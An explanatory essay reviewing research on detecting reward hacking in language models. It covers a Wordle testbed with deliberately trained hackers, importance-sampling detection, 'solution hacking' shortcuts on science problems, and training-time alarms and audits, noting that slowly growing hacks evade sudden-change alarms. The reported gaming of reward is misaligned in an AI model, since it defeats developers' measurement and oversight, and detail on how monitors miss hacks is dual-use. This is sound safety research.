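Developers sometimes want to judge a new model from records of an older one before letting the new model act. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a post from August 2026, tests whether such records can reveal hacking. Its results are exploratory because it used one random seed and a model with half a billion parameters.

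In Wordle, a player has six tries to guess a hidden word. Green tiles mark letters in the right place, and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere in the word. The author designed a flawed reward that was higher for yellow tiles than for green ones. The true score was higher for games solved in fewer turns.

Seven attempts to produce lasting hacking with GRPO failed, so the author trained hackers on examples from a program written to collect yellow tiles. One of the failed runs seemed to start hacking midway. Its games lengthened to an average of 5.38 turns and then 6.00, but were down to 3.75 by the end. The author interprets this as an exploit that appeared and then vanished. But all three averages are multiples of one eighth, after rounding, which is consistent with each coming from a single training group of eight games with the same hidden word. A couple of difficult words could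 therefore have made the games longer, and an automatic halt would have stopped the run unnecessarily.

The logs contained 2,000 games by an honestly trained model. Importance sampling, which EleutherAI also used to estimate rare exploits, weights each game by how much more likely another model is to play it. When the two models differ greatly, a few games have nearly all the weight, and the effective sample size approaches zero. The author decided in advance to treat estimates with an effective sample size below 0.05 as unreliable.

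| Model compared with the honest one | Flawed reward and true score, relative to the common starting model | Effective sample size | Share of guesses the honest model would hardly ever make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variation | Both nearly unchanged | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Better player | Both higher | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Worse player | Both lower | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Three hackers | Reward higher, true score lower | 0.00 | 0.15 to 0.16 |

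The effective sample size flagged all three hackers and the better player, but missed the worse player. It measures how much a model has changed, not whether the change is good. The author then compared a hacker with a harmless model at a similar distance from the honest one. Several of six statistics separated the two, but none met the preset condition for detecting hacking rather than distance.

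The last column separates the models better, though the author calls it only a candidate signal. A serious weakness is that a model that suddenly discovered a better way to play might also look like a hacker. Any newly discovered strategy, whether a clever solution or a cheat, is one the earlier model hardly ever used. The better Wordle player probably scored low on this measure because it had learned from more examples by the same teacher that trained the honest model's ancestor.

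Direct evaluation can also mislead. One model met the test for reward hacking because its true score had fallen by 0.051. When the same training was repeated twice, the score changed by −0.002 and +0.002, and the author withdrew the claim.

Another reward-hacking model solved 64.5% of its games, up from 53.0% for the starting model, but its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207 because it spent the first turns collecting yellow tiles. This counts as hacking only because the author wanted fast solutions. If the goal were to solve as many games as possible, the model would be an improvement.

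### Right answers found by searching

The same question arises in science problems when a model guesses an answer and checks it instead of deriving it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call this "solution hacking" if the model gets the correct answer through a shortcut that avoids the reasoning the problem was meant to test. This isn't an accepted error, because the answer is correct.

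Under their definition, whether a method is a hack depends on the role it plays. Testing possible roots of an equation is legitimate if that is an accepted method and the test is conclusive. Guessing a formula from memory is a hack if the problem asks for its derivation, but citing an established theorem as a starting point is fine.

One example from Ren and colleagues asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby odd numbers until it found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues classify this as a hack, partly because the model only checked that its candidate matched the product. But every whole number has exactly one prime factorisation, so a match proves that the answer is correct and unique. The objection must therefore be that the problem was supposed to require a number-theoretic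 derivation, which wouldn't matter to someone who only needed the factors.

Gandhi and colleagues, by contrast, counted similar behaviour as successful problem-solving in Countdown. Late in training, their Qwen model tried one expression after another until it hit the target. Any expression that works is a valid answer in Countdown, so searching is the task. Whether the behaviour is wanted depends on what the designers meant the task to require, so we can't tell from the learning dynamics or even from a perfect transcript of the model's reasoning.

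Ren and colleagues used a judging system to check 3,528 solutions by eleven models for solution hacking. It found hacking in 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. A separate test on easy textbook problems found only 2.2%. The increase with difficulty fits the growth laws, but the study tested finished models, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning caused the shortcuts or how quickly they appeared.

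The judging system agreed with experts on 75.4% of solutions. It found 61% of the hacks the experts identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. With these error rates, it would overestimate hacking whenever the true rate was below about 30%. The reported rates may therefore not be lower bounds, although the researchers treat them that way because the system misses many hacks. Only one expert labelled each solution, so the study doesn't measure how often experts agree with each other.

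When the researchers told three of the strongest models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to give up, the strictest wording cut the rate of solution hacking from 22.3% to 6.9%. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Much of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts, though some properly derived solutions were lost too. This trade might suit a developer who wants to measure reasoning better than an engineer who needs correct numbers.

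### When an alarm helps

An abrupt rise in reward is still useful because developers can use it to decide when to inspect the answers. By the time the reward has jumped, the new behaviour usually accounts for a large part of the accepted answers. If it accounts for half, a random sample of ten accepted answers will include at least one example 99.9% of the time. Reading ten answers takes little time compared with a training run, but the check works only if the readers know what the task requires and can recognise a violation.

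A sudden change may be a new solution, a cheat or something that hardly matters, such as a reflective habit that doesn't raise accuracy. Ending training at every sudden gain would therefore prevent useful discoveries as well as cheats. On HAS, this rule would have ended training after a plateau of about 450 steps, just as the model began to solve the puzzles. It would also have ended DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run at the jump in accuracy when DeepSeek raised the output limit.

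A short pause for inspection sets training back less, and saved checkpoints limit the damage when developers notice a problem late. Developers need to act quickly, because in Wang and colleagues' mathematics runs, hacks made up 92% of answers by step 20, only ten steps after the checkpoint they chose for repair. Hacking returned quickly in Beigi and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that going back to an earlier checkpoint won't help for long if the loophole stays open. Developers therefore also need to fix the verifier, starting with errors it accepts on many prompts.

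An alarm for sudden changes would miss hacking that grows slowly. In the programming runs of Wang and colleagues, hacking took 300 steps to reach 81%. If it rose evenly, it grew by at most about 5 percentage points in any 20 steps, so an alarm triggered by a 10-point rise over 20 steps would have missed it, though it would have caught the mathematics hack. The alarm would also have missed the faulty programs in Zhang's runs, because their share stayed steady.

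The reward may not rise when a hack replaces honest solutions. If the verifier accepts 99% of answers throughout, the share that use the hack can go from 5% to 95% without changing the reward. Forecasts based on a model's understanding of its verifier might give earlier warning, but they also depend on judges who can recognise an exploit.

Routine random audits would cover cases an alarm misses. If 1% of accepted answers are hacks and developers check five accepted answers at each training step, they should find the first hack after about 20 steps on average, no matter how slowly hacking is growing.
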